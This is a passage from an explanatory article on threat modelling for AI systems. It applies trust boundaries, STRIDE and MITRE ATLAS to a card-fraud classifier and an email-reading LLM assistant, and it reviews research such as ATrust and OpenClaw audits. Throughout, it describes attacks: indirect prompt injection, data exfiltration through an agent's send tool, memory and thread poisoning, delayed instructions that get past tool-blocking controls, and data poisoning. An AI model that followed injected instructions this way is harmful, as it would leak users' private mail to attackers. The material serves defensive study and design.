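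Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This removes one part of the trifecta, but the untrusted text and the private data remain together in the prompt, so a customer who later connects a tool that can send data out may recreate the vulnerability.

### Boundaries inside the assistant program

The diagram shows the assistant program as a single process, with no separate arrows for fetching mail, adding notes, building the prompt, reading the model's output or running the tools. Microsoft calls the part that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary". It reports that, in many teams' experience, failures happen more often where one component hands over to another than at the boundaries that are easiest to see.

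Prompt assembly is an unusual boundary because it enforces nothing unless somebody writes code for it. But it is the last place where the program can still identify the source of each piece of text. A team can show this in the diagram by splitting the process into a message reader, a prompt builder and a tool runner. Trust levels are attached at the arrow into the prompt builder and applied at the arrow into the tool runner. Microsoft also advises teams to document tool permissions during design, and these could be listed beside the tool runner.

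A study of real vulnerabilities supports looking for trust boundaries inside the program. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose incidents MITRE also investigated. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and can use its files, browser and stored passwords. Every part of the program has the same privileges, so a definition of trust boundaries based on privilege would place no boundaries inside it.

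The researchers started with a data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools, and where the agent contacts the network. At each one they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which code stood between the two. These questions led them to five narrower boundaries in the code. They then wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities.

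| Boundary in the code | What the program should check | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt or memory | Is it safe to place among trusted instructions? | 3 | 4 |
| Values entering a command or a tool loader | Are they safe to run? | 5 | 3 |
| Actions on files and other resources | Do they stay within their limits? | 14 | 12 |
| Web requests, logs and error messages | Are they safe to send or record? | 13 | 7 |
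| Callers reaching a function | May this caller use it? | 9 | 4 |

The last two columns count detection rules, not vulnerabilities. Filesystem and network flaws have more rules because they take more forms in code, so the lower count for prompt handling doesn't mean it poses the least danger.

Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They discarded 130 because they couldn't recover the fix and 26 because the files contained no code they could scan, which left 446. The most common type was authorisation bypass, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) with 31 and command injection with 30.

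These are familiar software flaws, and some require no prompt injection. In one case, an attacker could exploit a web address that the agent wrote into an error message. In another, the name of a folder was inserted directly into the system prompt. An agent could still be vulnerable even if its model refused every malicious instruction.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their rules from 229 advisories and tested them on the 217 that appeared later. On the later group, the new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The test was generous, however, because it counted a vulnerability as detected if a rule flagged anything in a file that the repair had changed, and a rule that flags a lot of code will sometimes flag the right file for the wrong reason.

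Using the new rules, the two programs produced 7,229 findings on the live version of OpenClaw. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged six correct, or about one in eight. The rules suit a dedicated audit better than daily use by a small team, and nobody has yet tested them on another agent.

The last row may be the most useful one for the email assistant. B1 is the only flow without outsider influence, so a team that follows the propagation rule might add no checks there. The program still has to check whether the employee may use this mailbox and ask for this action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that an agent's own valid credential may give it access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

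### A boundary that grows during the task

Strict boundaries can stop an assistant from doing legitimate work. Suppose the employee asks it to book a table on a website, and the site sends a verification code by email. Her request doesn't mention the code, but the assistant can't complete the booking without it. A defence that trusts only the request would reject the code along with any malicious instructions.

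Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, propose that the trusted part should grow as the task proceeds. Let E₀ be the user's request, which is all that the system trusts at the start. After each tool call, a small language model divides the result into pieces and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task, given everything the system has accepted so far. The system condenses the related pieces into a set ΔEₜ and adds them:

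Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + ΔEₜ.

The agent uses the larger set to choose its next action. In the booking example, the verification code belongs in the set, but an instruction to forward the employee's invoices does not, because it is unrelated to the booking.

Zhang and Lu tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDyn, a set of 60 long tasks with 560 attacks. The tasks often require the agent to follow instructions found in outside sources.

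| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 63.33% | 61.13% | 4.37% |

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, derives its security policy mainly from the user's request. It stopped every attack on this benchmark but completed none of the tasks. On the more conventional AgentDojo tasks, it completed 33.88% when there was no attack.

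Zhang and Lu tested whether information from earlier steps helped the labelling model. They kept the same model but had it judge every piece only against the original request. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 14.04% of the time under this restriction, compared with 3.61% for the full system. The earlier information evidently helped the labelling model recognise what didn't belong.

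Most of the models in these tests are old, and newer ones may have less need of added defences. On AgentDojo, 46.71% of attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o, compared with 8.32% against the more recent Kimi-K2.5. The lower rate is still about one attack in twelve, and those attacks were not reworded as a determined attacker would try to do.

Attacks aimed at ATrust itself were more successful. Zhang and Lu used an automated method to improve the malicious instructions, which raised the success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 3.61% to 8.26%. Adding one sentence that vouched for the untrusted sources raised it to 12.11%, more than triple the original rate. ATrust still prevented most attacks, since the undefended agent's rate was 50.19%.

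ATrust's labelling model reads the attacker's text to judge it, which is the weakness Brauchler warns about when he says that language models should not validate each other's output. Training helps a good deal. When the researchers replaced the trained model with general-purpose models, attacks succeeded 23.74% and 35.06% of the time. But the label is still a prediction, so a company that treats it as an endorsement accepts some chance of error each time.

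A message can also be related to the task without being trustworthy. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, a message saying that the supplier has a new bank account is closely related to the task, so ATrust would probably accept it, whoever sent it. The company would be safer if ordinary code compared the account number with the one in the company's records and stopped the payment when they differed.

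## Deciding which attacks apply to a given system

Comparing account numbers stops one kind of fraud, but the company also needs a way to decide which other attacks deserve the same effort without discussing every entry in a catalogue. Filtering ATLAS by platform left 135 entries for the email assistant and 99 for the bank. The marked diagrams can help narrow these lists further, because an attack can apply only if somebody can reach the parts of the system that the attack needs.

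### The procedure

1. **Draw the flows.** Include everything that arrives before the system goes live, such as training data, bought files and software packages.
2. **Mark the boundaries.** Mark each flow that crosses one, then follow outsider influence into the flows that don't.
3. **List what each outsider can do.** At each crossing, write down what the outsider can send, alter or observe, and which later flows this affects.
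4. **Write down the precondition of each catalogue entry.** This is the access or information without which the attack can't happen.
5. **Keep an entry only if some flow meets its precondition.** Note the flow beside each entry that stays and the reason beside each entry that goes.
6. **Rank what remains** by impact and by the evidence that the attack works.

The first two steps are complete for both examples. Step 3 gives this table.

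| Outsider | Can send or alter | Can observe | Can influence indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Payments (A1) | Decisions (A2) | Training data and later models (A3, A6–A8) |
| Cardholder | Fraud reports (A4) | Nothing on the diagram | Training data and later models (A6–A8) |
| Data vendor | Device reputations (A5) | Nothing on the diagram | Training data and later models (A6–A8) |
| Outside sender | Mail (B2) | Nothing on the diagram | Everything from B3 to B9 |
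| Outside recipient | Nothing on the diagram | Outgoing mail (B6) | Nothing on the diagram |
| Hosted model's owner | Text and tool calls (B5) | Prompts (B4) | Outgoing mail, notes and answers (B6–B9) |

Separate rows show what each party can do alone. To extract the bank's model, an attacker has to submit inputs and see the answers, and a merchant can do both. The data vendor can corrupt the training data but never sees a decision, so it would need a merchant's help to extract the model. The same thief can easily be both an outside sender and an outside recipient, although the two have separate rows.

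Step 4 takes the most work because ATLAS has no field for preconditions, so the team has to infer them from the descriptions. That looks easy for Invert AI Model, since MITRE states that the attack exploits confidence scores. It is harder for Training Data Poisoning. The entry names two ways to reach the data, gaining access to the training pipeline and compromising the supply chain, and the dishonest merchant does neither. But it also covers manipulating "feedback and data-collection processes", which fairly describes his small fraudulent charges. The precondition should therefore be influence over the training data, however the attacker gets it.

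Some preconditions have two parts. For example, a backdoor attack requires an attacker who can both influence training and control a later input, so its catalogue entry stays only if the diagram shows that someone can do both. At the bank, the merchant can do both through its payments.

Writing the preconditions for the 143 entries up to AML.T0090 would take nearly five hours at two minutes each. But the preconditions depend on the attack, not the system, so a team can reuse them for its other systems and update them when MITRE changes an entry.

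### STRIDE

Teams often use STRIDE to consider what could go wrong at each place in a diagram. It stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (Wong, Chekole and colleagues, 2021) reports that Microsoft developed it for its own programmers. Each threat violates one security property and suggests a question about a flow such as A4, the cardholders' fraud reports.

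| Threat | Property at risk | Question about A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Could somebody file a report in another person's name? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could somebody change a report on its way to the bank? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Could a cardholder deny having filed a report? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could an outsider read the reports? |
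| Denial of service | Availability | Could a flood of reports keep out genuine ones? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Could the reporting form let a cardholder change other records? |

Wong and colleagues distinguish between applying STRIDE to each component in turn (**STRIDE-per-element**) and applying it to what passes between a pair of components (**STRIDE-per-interaction**).

Not every threat applies to every element. A database can't pretend to be a customer, for example. In the usual per-element version, the analyst asks about all six threats for a process, but only about spoofing and repudiation for an external entity. For a data flow or a data store, the analyst asks about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and also about repudiation if a store holds logs. Leaving out the extra question for logs, the bank has three external entities, two processes,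 two stores and eight flows, which makes 6 + 12 + 6 + 24 = 48 questions. The email assistant has four external entities, one process, two stores and nine flows, which makes 8 + 6 + 6 + 27 = 47.

In the per-interaction version, asking about all six threats for every flow would take 48 questions for the bank and 54 for the assistant. Asking only about the bank's four flows that cross a trust boundary would halve its total, but would skip A6, where outsiders' data enters the training job.

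### What STRIDE and ATLAS each supply

STRIDE prompts an engineer to consider threats at each place in the diagram, but it doesn't cover how an attacker might carry them out. At A6, "tampering" might lead her to check who can edit the transaction store. She could find the permissions correct and move on, even though the merchant's payments are already in the store.

ATLAS lists known ways of carrying out the threat. Its poisoning entry mentions altered labels, targeted errors and behaviour that can persist in a model after the poisoned data has gone. But the bank can't learn from it that A6 is the place to look. Wong and colleagues make a similar complaint about ATT&CK's coverage of containers, which are packages that hold software and everything it needs to run. They say it concentrates on adversaries' techniques without tracing how people use containers or recommending mitigations that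 suit the context. They used STRIDE-per-element for their own analysis, starting with a diagram that follows a program from its developer to the machine that runs it.

The company can use STRIDE in step 3 to identify what outsiders could do at each flow, then use ATLAS in steps 4 and 5 to find what attackers have done with similar access. Using STRIDE can also reveal threats that nobody has catalogued yet, which searching ATLAS can't do.

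### STRIDE-AI

The standard STRIDE questions fit some machine learning attacks poorly. For example, a cardholder might log in to her own account and report a legitimate purchase as fraud. She hasn't impersonated anyone, and nobody has altered her report in transit, but the bank will train its next model on a false label. A merchant who splits a purchase into smaller payments is even harder to classify, because the payments are genuine and come from his own terminal.

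STRIDE-AI adapts STRIDE by starting with the assets of a machine learning system. *ML Lifecycle*, a set of lecture slides on the technique, lists these as training and test data, the model's results and parameters, storage, and the machines on the network. The analyst considers how each asset could fail and which of six security properties the failure would violate. Each STRIDE threat has a definition specific to machine learning as well as its general one.

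If the labels are treated as an asset, the false report clearly violates their integrity, even if the cardholder logged in properly. The split purchase violates the integrity of the model's results. STRIDE-AI also keeps the drawing, since its steps include marking trust boundaries and identifying entry points.

The slides apply the method to a system in which a source called LIGHT streams training data to a platform called TOREADOR. A **threat tree** branches into the ways an attacker could tamper with this stream, such as using an unauthenticated connection or stealing a password. A security control prunes the tree by removing branches. For example, authenticating the connection removes the unauthenticated connection branch but not the stolen password branch.

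The main danger at the bank is a source that uses its own valid password to send bad data, and none of the access routes in that tree covers this. A second tree covers what an attacker might do to the data, including adding items with random labels and flipping existing labels, and it would apply to a dishonest source as well as to an intruder. The bank would need both trees, with "an authorised source lies" added as a branch of the first.

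### Twelve techniques in two systems

The table applies step 5 to twelve ATLAS techniques. Their names, identifiers and maturity labels come from MITRE's July 2026 file. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up text for a language model to use.

| ATLAS technique | Maturity | Precondition | Card-fraud classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | An outsider can influence the owner's training data | **Yes:** A1, A4 and A5, through A6 | **No:** the company trains no model |
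| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized | An outsider controls an input that a predictive model judges | **Yes:** A1 | **No:** it has no predictive model |
| Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Feasible | An outsider can query a model that learned from the owner's private records | **Yes:** A1 and A2 | **No:** the model did not learn from the company's records |
| Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Feasible | The same, and (on MITRE's description) the answers include confidence scores | **No:** A2 carries only a decision | **No:** the model did not learn from the company's records |
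| Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Realized | An outsider can collect answers from the owner's private model | **Yes:** A1 and A2 | **No:** the company owns no model |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Realized | A supplier provides data, software, hardware or a model | **Yes:** A5 | **Yes:** B5 |
| Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Demonstrated | An outsider can send many inputs or costly ones | **Yes:** A1 | **Yes:** B2, through B3 and B4 |
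| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Realized | An outsider can use the language model | **No:** it has no language model | **No:** only employees can use B1 |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated | A language model reads text that an outsider can write | **No:** it has no language model | **Yes:** B2, through B3 and B4 |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Demonstrated | An outsider can add text to a store that a program searches for a language model | **No:** it has no language model | **Yes:** B2 and B3 |
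| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Demonstrated | Text with outsider influence can enter an agent's saved notes | **No:** it has no agent | **Yes:** B7 and B8 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Realized | An outsider can influence an agent and read what one of its tools writes | **No:** it has no agent | **Yes:** B5 and B6 |

Six techniques survive for each system, but only supply chain compromise and denial of service survive for both.

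The platform filter would have kept seven of the twelve entries for the bank and eleven for the assistant. The diagram removes one more for the bank, Invert AI Model, and five more for the assistant. Most of those five concern a model's training data or ownership, which the assistant's owners have handed to another firm. These results can't be used to predict what share of the whole catalogue would remain, because the twelve entries are too few and were deliberately varied.

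The flows in the table are more useful to the bank than the shorter list. For Training Data Poisoning, the platform filter shows only that the attack applies to predictive models, while the table lists three places where bad data could enter, each controlled by a different party.

Several answers depend on judgements or assumptions that the team should record. Direct prompt injection does not apply because the assistant's boundary separates the company from outsiders, and only employees write requests. If the programmers drew the boundary around their own code, or worried about a dishonest employee, B1 would meet the precondition and the count would rise to seven. An outsider with a stolen password could also use B1, but ATLAS treats logging in that way as an earlier step, called Valid Accounts.

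The company also assumes that the hosted model's owner doesn't train on its customers' prompts. If the owner does, a stranger's email could reach a training job through B2, B3 and B4, and the company's own records could end up in a model that outsiders can query. The company should check the contract for this, since the diagram doesn't show it.

If a diagram omits a flow, the team may wrongly rule out an attack. The bank's training job installs software packages, which also come from outside suppliers, but the diagram has no arrow for them. Supply Chain Compromise stays on the list only because of the vendor's data. If the bank cancelled the vendor's contract, a team relying on the same diagram would wrongly remove the attack.

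### Changing one design choice at a time

A team can use the same table to compare designs before it builds anything. If a design change leaves no flow that meets an attack's precondition, the attack is impossible and the team should delete its entry. If a flow still meets the precondition but the attacker needs more queries, money or luck, the attack is only harder and the entry should stay. For example, a filter that catches 95% of malicious emails would leave indirect prompt injection on the list with a lower rank.

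Suppose the classifier stops using cardholders' reports as labels, and the bank instead pays analysts to label a sample of payments. The number of applicable attacks stays at six, because Training Data Poisoning is still possible through the merchants' payments and the vendor's data.

Removing cardholders' reports from the training job does make one attack in that entry impossible. A gang could previously open accounts, buy goods from an honest shop and report the purchases as fraud, so that the next model declined the shop's customers. The merchant's attack only becomes harder, because his small fraudulent charges still reach the training job, but an analyst may notice what a cardholder would overlook. The change would help less if analysts consulted the cardholders' reports when choosing labels.

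When the classifier returns a numerical score, the count rises to seven, because A2 meets the precondition implied by MITRE's description of Invert AI Model. Membership inference, extraction and evasion were already possible, but the score makes them easier.

The simple fraud model from earlier shows how much easier evasion becomes when the attacker can see scores. The bank declines the merchant's payment with the amount at 0.8, and he wants to know how far to lower it. If the bank returns scores, he sees 1.2 for that payment. He submits another at 0.7, sees 0.9 and calculates that the score will reach zero at 0.4, where the bank approves. If the bank returns only decisions, he can keep halving the range between 0 and 0.8, and would need about seven more payments to find the limit to within 0.01. Both methods work, but seven odd payments give the bank more chances to notice than one.

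The bank might also reveal scores by accident. ATLAS covers this in an entry outside the twelve, Discover AI Model Outputs, which is about scores that the system doesn't need to provide and users aren't meant to see. An attacker might find them in logs or in an unused field of a reply. The bank's "no" for Invert AI Model is therefore correct only if A2 carries nothing except the decision.

That "no" also relies on MITRE's description of the attack, which is narrower than the research. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) presents a version that needs only the model's predicted labels. A team that counts such attacks would keep the entry. The bank would then have seven entries left whether or not the model returned scores, and returning a score would only make inversion easier. The team should record the reason for every deletion (here, "requires confidence scores")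 so that it can restore an entry if the reason proves wrong.

**The assistant loses its send function.** Without B6, it has no tool that writes anywhere an outsider can read, so Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation becomes impossible and the count falls to five.

An attacker can still steal private text from the mailbox through the address of an image that the program loads with an answer. ATLAS lists this separately as LLM Response Rendering, which MITRE rates as Demonstrated. To prevent it, the company would have to stop the program from loading outside images. Even then, the employee could still click on a link or follow false advice in the answer.

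**The assistant loses its memory.** Without B7 and B8, nobody can poison the saved notes, and the count again falls to five. The assistant also can no longer use saved details, such as the supplier's preference for mornings.

An attacker may still be able to influence later work. If the program keeps long conversations open, an instruction can last for the rest of the conversation. ATLAS lists this as a separate form of context poisoning called Thread. In a related technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, the attacker tells the model to wait for a later event, such as the next request. This can get past a control that blocks sensitive tools only while the model is processing untrusted text. The malicious message also remains in the mailbox, where a search next month could find it again.

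| Design | Survivors | Becomes possible or impossible | Becomes easier or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier as drawn | 6 | | |
| No cardholder labels | 6 | No change among the twelve | Poisoning is harder |
| Numerical score | 7 | Inversion from confidence scores becomes possible | Membership inference, extraction and evasion are easier |
| Assistant as drawn | 6 | | |
| No send function | 5 | Exfiltration through a tool becomes impossible | Theft of mail is harder |
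| No memory | 5 | Memory poisoning becomes impossible | Lasting influence is harder |

The number of attacks that still apply to a system is a poor measure of its safety. Removing either the send function or the memory lowers the count by one, but removing the send function matters more if the company mainly fears losing confidential mail. Replacing the cardholder labels closes a real route for attackers but leaves the count unchanged.

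### Ranking the survivors

ATLAS's maturity labels provide some of the evidence for step 6. The team has to assess the impact itself, because the same technique's impact can range from trivial to ruinous depending on the system.

The bank might reasonably put evasion first, since attackers already use it and each success costs the bank money. Poisoning would come close behind, because a successful campaign could affect decisions for a year. Membership inference could go last, because it is only Feasible and a merchant who confirms that one of his own payments was in the training data learns almost nothing.

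Rating each technique by the impact of the worst attack it could help to complete is better than ranking by label alone. For the assistant, labels would put exfiltration through a tool, which is Realized, above indirect prompt injection, which is only Demonstrated. Yet a stranger who can only send mail needs the injection to make the assistant use the tool. Rating by impact would rank the two techniques equally at the top, because together they could let an attacker steal the company's whole mailbox.

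Some teams score threats. *ML Lifecycle* demonstrates DREAD, which rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds the ratings. In one example, an attacker intercepts a connection and substitutes false training data. This threat scores 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 16, although the slides give the scale as 1 to 15.

A larger problem is that adding the ratings gives damage only a fifth of the weight. If each rating runs from 1 to 5, a threat with 5 for damage and 1 for everything else scores 9, while one with 1 for damage and 3 for everything else scores 13. The bank would then deal with the less damaging threat first. According to the slides, Microsoft developed DREAD and then abandoned it, though the cloud software project OpenStack still uses it.

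Rehearsing an attack on the team's own system gives better evidence than a label or a score. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project produced guidance for imitating attacks on AI systems. Its first scenarios involve prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and users can choose which model to test. If the assistant forwards a harmless test document to an outside address, the company knows the attack is realistic. A failed attempt shows only that those particular messages didn't work.

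### ThreMoLIA

Much of the procedure is clerical, which makes automation attractive. In 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed ThreMoLIA, a tool that would use a language model to draft threat models for applications that themselves contain language models. They want to reduce the time and the number of security experts that threat modelling requires.

Their method follows roughly the same order. It starts with a data-flow diagram based on design documents and requirements. The next stage applies ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models or STRIDE to find threats, then uses ATLAS to describe the relevant attacks and suggest mitigations. The method has no separate step for recording preconditions, so keeping or dropping an entry would depend largely on the model's judgement.

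The tool would also use threat models from earlier sessions and similar projects, and monitoring data from the running application. When a programmer adds a component, it would produce a new threat model for people to review at their next session. This would suit the email assistant, whose list of attacks can change whenever somebody connects a tool to it. But Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that language models tend to be biased towards text written by other language models. If the tool reused its own drafts, it could give an early mistake more weight than a human expert's correction.

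A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the design includes quality checks. One checks the output's format, and others test **metamorphic relationships**, which are rules about how an output should change when the input changes. These rules are useful when nobody knows the complete correct answer. The recounts above provide examples. If a tester deletes B7 and B8 from the assistant's diagram, the new threat model should lose memory poisoning but keep indirect prompt injection. If she gives the classifier a numerical output, inversion should appear or move up the ranking. ThreMoLIA would combine the results of its checks into a "health score" for the user. However, Jedrzejewski and colleagues say the field lacks established measures of a threat model's quality, which they need before they can write good rules.

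So far, Jedrzejewski and colleagues have reported one small test. They described the architecture of a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model, without giving it worked examples or using the planned document search. ChatGPT mentioned both the OWASP list and ATLAS. It offered to analyse either the whole system or a single component, and asked which framework to use, but didn't specify a method such as STRIDE. They found the result encouraging enough to continue.

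The test shows that the model could recognise the task and name two relevant frameworks. It did not measure how many threats the model found or missed, or how many of its suggestions could not apply. The model is now several generations old, so a newer one could easily do better.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues collected possible quality measures from the literature and asked three security researchers to assess them. For later work, the team planned to build a benchmark, compare ThreMoLIA with the tools its industrial partner already uses, and study it on several of the partner's products.

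Any such tool also needs a current copy of the catalogue. The paper's comparison of ATLAS with the OWASP list includes the technique LLM Plugin Compromise. According to MITRE ATLAS, that technique became AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025, in the same release that added memory poisoning and exfiltration through an agent's tools. A tool using the older copy could have followed every step correctly and still missed two of the email assistant's six surviving attacks.

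## Whether trust boundaries lead analysts to the right attacks

A team that picks its attacks from a marked diagram, whether by hand or with a tool like ThreMoLIA, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. An attacker has to influence or observe the system through some flow.
2. That flow starts or ends outside a trust boundary.
3. Analysts can find the trust boundaries by drawing a diagram.
4. Analysts who know the boundaries identify the relevant attacks better than analysts who read through a catalogue.

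The argument is useful only if "flow" and "outside" are defined narrowly enough to leave something out, and then premises 1 and 2 have exceptions. Broad definitions easily remove the exceptions. If "flow" includes every way of affecting a system, even walking off with a laptop, then every attack uses one. If "outside" includes everyone the owners have any reason to distrust, then every attacker is outside. But broader definitions also give analysts more to find, which makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. If analysts end up marking everything, the marks don't help them choose, which undermines premise 4.

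### Harm without an attacker

AI systems also cause harm that nobody intended. Microsoft describes three patterns of accidental misuse: people overestimate what a model can do, use its answers for purposes its designers didn't have in mind, or accept a wrong answer because the system's design makes the error hard to spot. Microsoft wants threat modelling to treat these problems as seriously as security failures.

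Suppose an honest supplier writes that delivery is free on orders over £500, and the email assistant tells the employee only that delivery is free. She orders £200 of goods, and the company has to pay for delivery. The diagram marks the assistant's answer (B9) as carrying outsider influence, but it would mark a correct answer the same way. The mark leads the team to look for someone who might have tampered with the answer, even though nobody did.

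Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, argues that researchers concentrate on adversarial attacks while organisations mostly suffer from other problems. He took 133 incidents dated from 30 May to 17 November 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and sorted them into nine categories.

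| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% |

Poisoning, evasion and model theft all fall within the nine incidents in the last row. This seems to be a weakness in a method that has analysts spend so much effort on these attacks.

However, these figures don't show how many of the incidents were attacks on AI systems. Huwyler's "misuse" category combines prompt injection, which is an attack on a model, with deepfakes and disinformation, in which somebody uses a model against other people, and he doesn't give separate counts. Attacks on AI systems could therefore account for anywhere from 7 of the 133 incidents (5%), if only the supply chain cases qualify, to 97 (73%), if everything except unreliable outputs does.

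Huwyler also contradicts himself about the 133 incidents. In his account of the method, they span 2019 to 2025 and the most common failures are unreliable outputs and biases, but in his results they span less than six months and biases are rare. He never counts how many research papers cover each category, so his claim about what researchers emphasise is not based on any measurement.

Still, the 36 cases of unreliable output are hard to dismiss, because Huwyler defines the category as errors that occur without outside manipulation. Premise 1 is true of attacks, but a team that looks only for attacks will miss a good deal of harm.

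The diagram can help a little here. A2, B6 and B9 are the flows that end with a person who may act on the system's output, and for each one the team can ask what would happen if the content were wrong for any reason. The resulting safeguards often work against attackers too. For example, showing the supplier's original sentence beside the assistant's answer would help the employee notice both an accidental misreading and a false answer caused by a malicious message.

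### Insiders and compromised parts

An engineer at the bank can write to the model store. She could replace the model file with one that approves her friends' payments, without using any data flow from outside the bank.

Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that most threat modelling methods overlook people like the engineer. He thinks they assume an outside attacker, a single owner, and permissions that keep the system safe as long as everybody stays within them. He distinguishes authorisation, which determines whether somebody may take an action, from authority, which is everything that person could bring about. The engineer is authorised to replace model files, so her authority extends to every payment the bank approves.

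The definition of a trust boundary can cover the engineer, because the bank may give her a lower trust level than the model store. She then gets her own row in the table of what each outsider can do, which records that she can alter the model file (A8) and observe everything in it. This adds Invert AI Model to the bank's list, bringing the count from six of the twelve techniques to seven. That technique was off the list because merchants see only "approve" or "decline", but the engineer can run the model herself and read its scores. Extraction was already on the list, and she can do it by copying a file.

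So premise 2 can still hold when some attackers are insiders, provided that the team names them. But the diagram doesn't show which insiders to name.

Beyer also cites the theft of $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Attackers put malicious code into Safe{Wallet}, the software Bybit's signers used to approve transactions, and the signers unknowingly approved a transfer to the thieves. Checking permissions would not have helped, because the signers had permission to approve transfers. But this is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it seems, because another organisation makes Safe{Wallet}. If Bybit had drawn the software as a supplier's product, the diagram would have shown a boundary between it and the signers.

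A common way to deal with insiders is to "assume breach", or plan as though an attacker already controls part of the system. Marshall and colleagues gave this advice for training data and its providers. Beyer extends it to every place where data, control or authority passes from one party to another, asking each time what would happen if the source were already compromised.

Taken literally, the advice would make all seventeen flows in the two example systems cross a boundary, so the boundaries would not help analysts decide where to look. A more selective version is to assume that an attacker controls one part at a time. The bank runs four parts and the company three, so this takes seven extra passes.

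The passes can reveal unexpected attacks. An attacker who controlled only the email assistant's memory could use a planted note to steal mail from the mailbox, even though the memory seems harmless by comparison.

Passes like these still cover only attackers who work alone. Beyer complains that no mainstream method examines combinations of people, although many controls depend on two people not cooperating. If the company requires an employee to approve every outgoing message, an employee working with the supplier defeats the control. Checking every combination is impractical, since ten parties make 45 pairs. A team could examine only the pairs in which one party is supposed to check the other. Beyer similarly reserves this step for groups that could coordinate, such as committees and people who sign transactions jointly.

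### What a diagram leaves out

Premise 3 depends on the diagram containing the information analysts need. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security Threat Modeling* that data-flow diagrams omit too much of it. They identify four gaps: security measures and the assumptions behind them, the types of data, the lower layers of software a system relies on, and where each part runs.

The trust boundary is one of their examples, because analysts use the same line in at least three ways. It can separide different levels of trust or privilege, mark the parts that an outside attacker supposedly can't reach, or show which parts run in the same place. Suppose one engineer draws a box around the training job and the model store in the bank's diagram to show that both run in the same data centre. A colleague may take the box to mean that outsiders can't affect the training job, and so leave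 poisoning off the list of attacks.

In a reply on Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack says he thinks a trust boundary can also indicate that some control separates two parties. If the mailbox accepts everything, an analyst who used only this meaning would have no reason to draw a line where strangers' mail enters it (B2).

Sion and colleagues also object that a diagram doesn't show whether a program treats its input as data or as code. They had SQL injection in mind, but the objection applies even better to prompts. The label on B3, "messages that bear on the request", would be the same if the messages went to a program that only counted words, where a hidden instruction would do nothing. The company could fix this by adding a column to its table of flows to record whether the receiving part might follow an instruction in what it receives.

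The gap in lower layers is harder to fill. In the hospital system that Sion and colleagues use as an example, one flow of health data is labelled "encrypted". The protection comes from TLS, the standard protocol for securing web traffic, not from the hospital's own program. The bank's vendor data (A5) could have the same label. If an engineer turned off the check that the file comes from the vendor's server, someone else on the network could supply a false file, and the diagram would not change.

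Sion and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they illustrate these gaps but don't test how often the gaps cause analysts to miss a threat. They want a richer notation but admit that it would be harder to adopt. Shostack recommends the paper but disputes that a single standard of "enough" could suit every organisation. He and Sion later worked with Faily, Scandariato and others on *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (2020). The group accepts that the diagrams' limited meaning makes them difficult to reason about, but warns that adding more could take away the simplicity that makes people use them.

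Analysts have to make assumptions about whatever the diagram leaves out. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) summarises a study by Van Landuyt and Joosen of the assumptions students made during STRIDE analyses. The students used most of their assumptions to justify a threat or rule one out, and 78% of the assumptions referred directly to security.

A single assumption can remove several attacks from a list. For example, the company assumes that the hosted model's owner doesn't train on its customers' prompts, so the email assistant's list leaves out both training data poisoning and membership inference. Others can check such an assumption only if the team has written it down.

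Agents cause a different problem, because the system may change after the team has drawn it. Microsoft notes that agents expand a system through their tools and memory, and advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not as the design documents describe it. For example, if an employee connects the assistant to her calendar, strangers can get text into the prompt by sending her invitations, and the existing diagram doesn't show that route.

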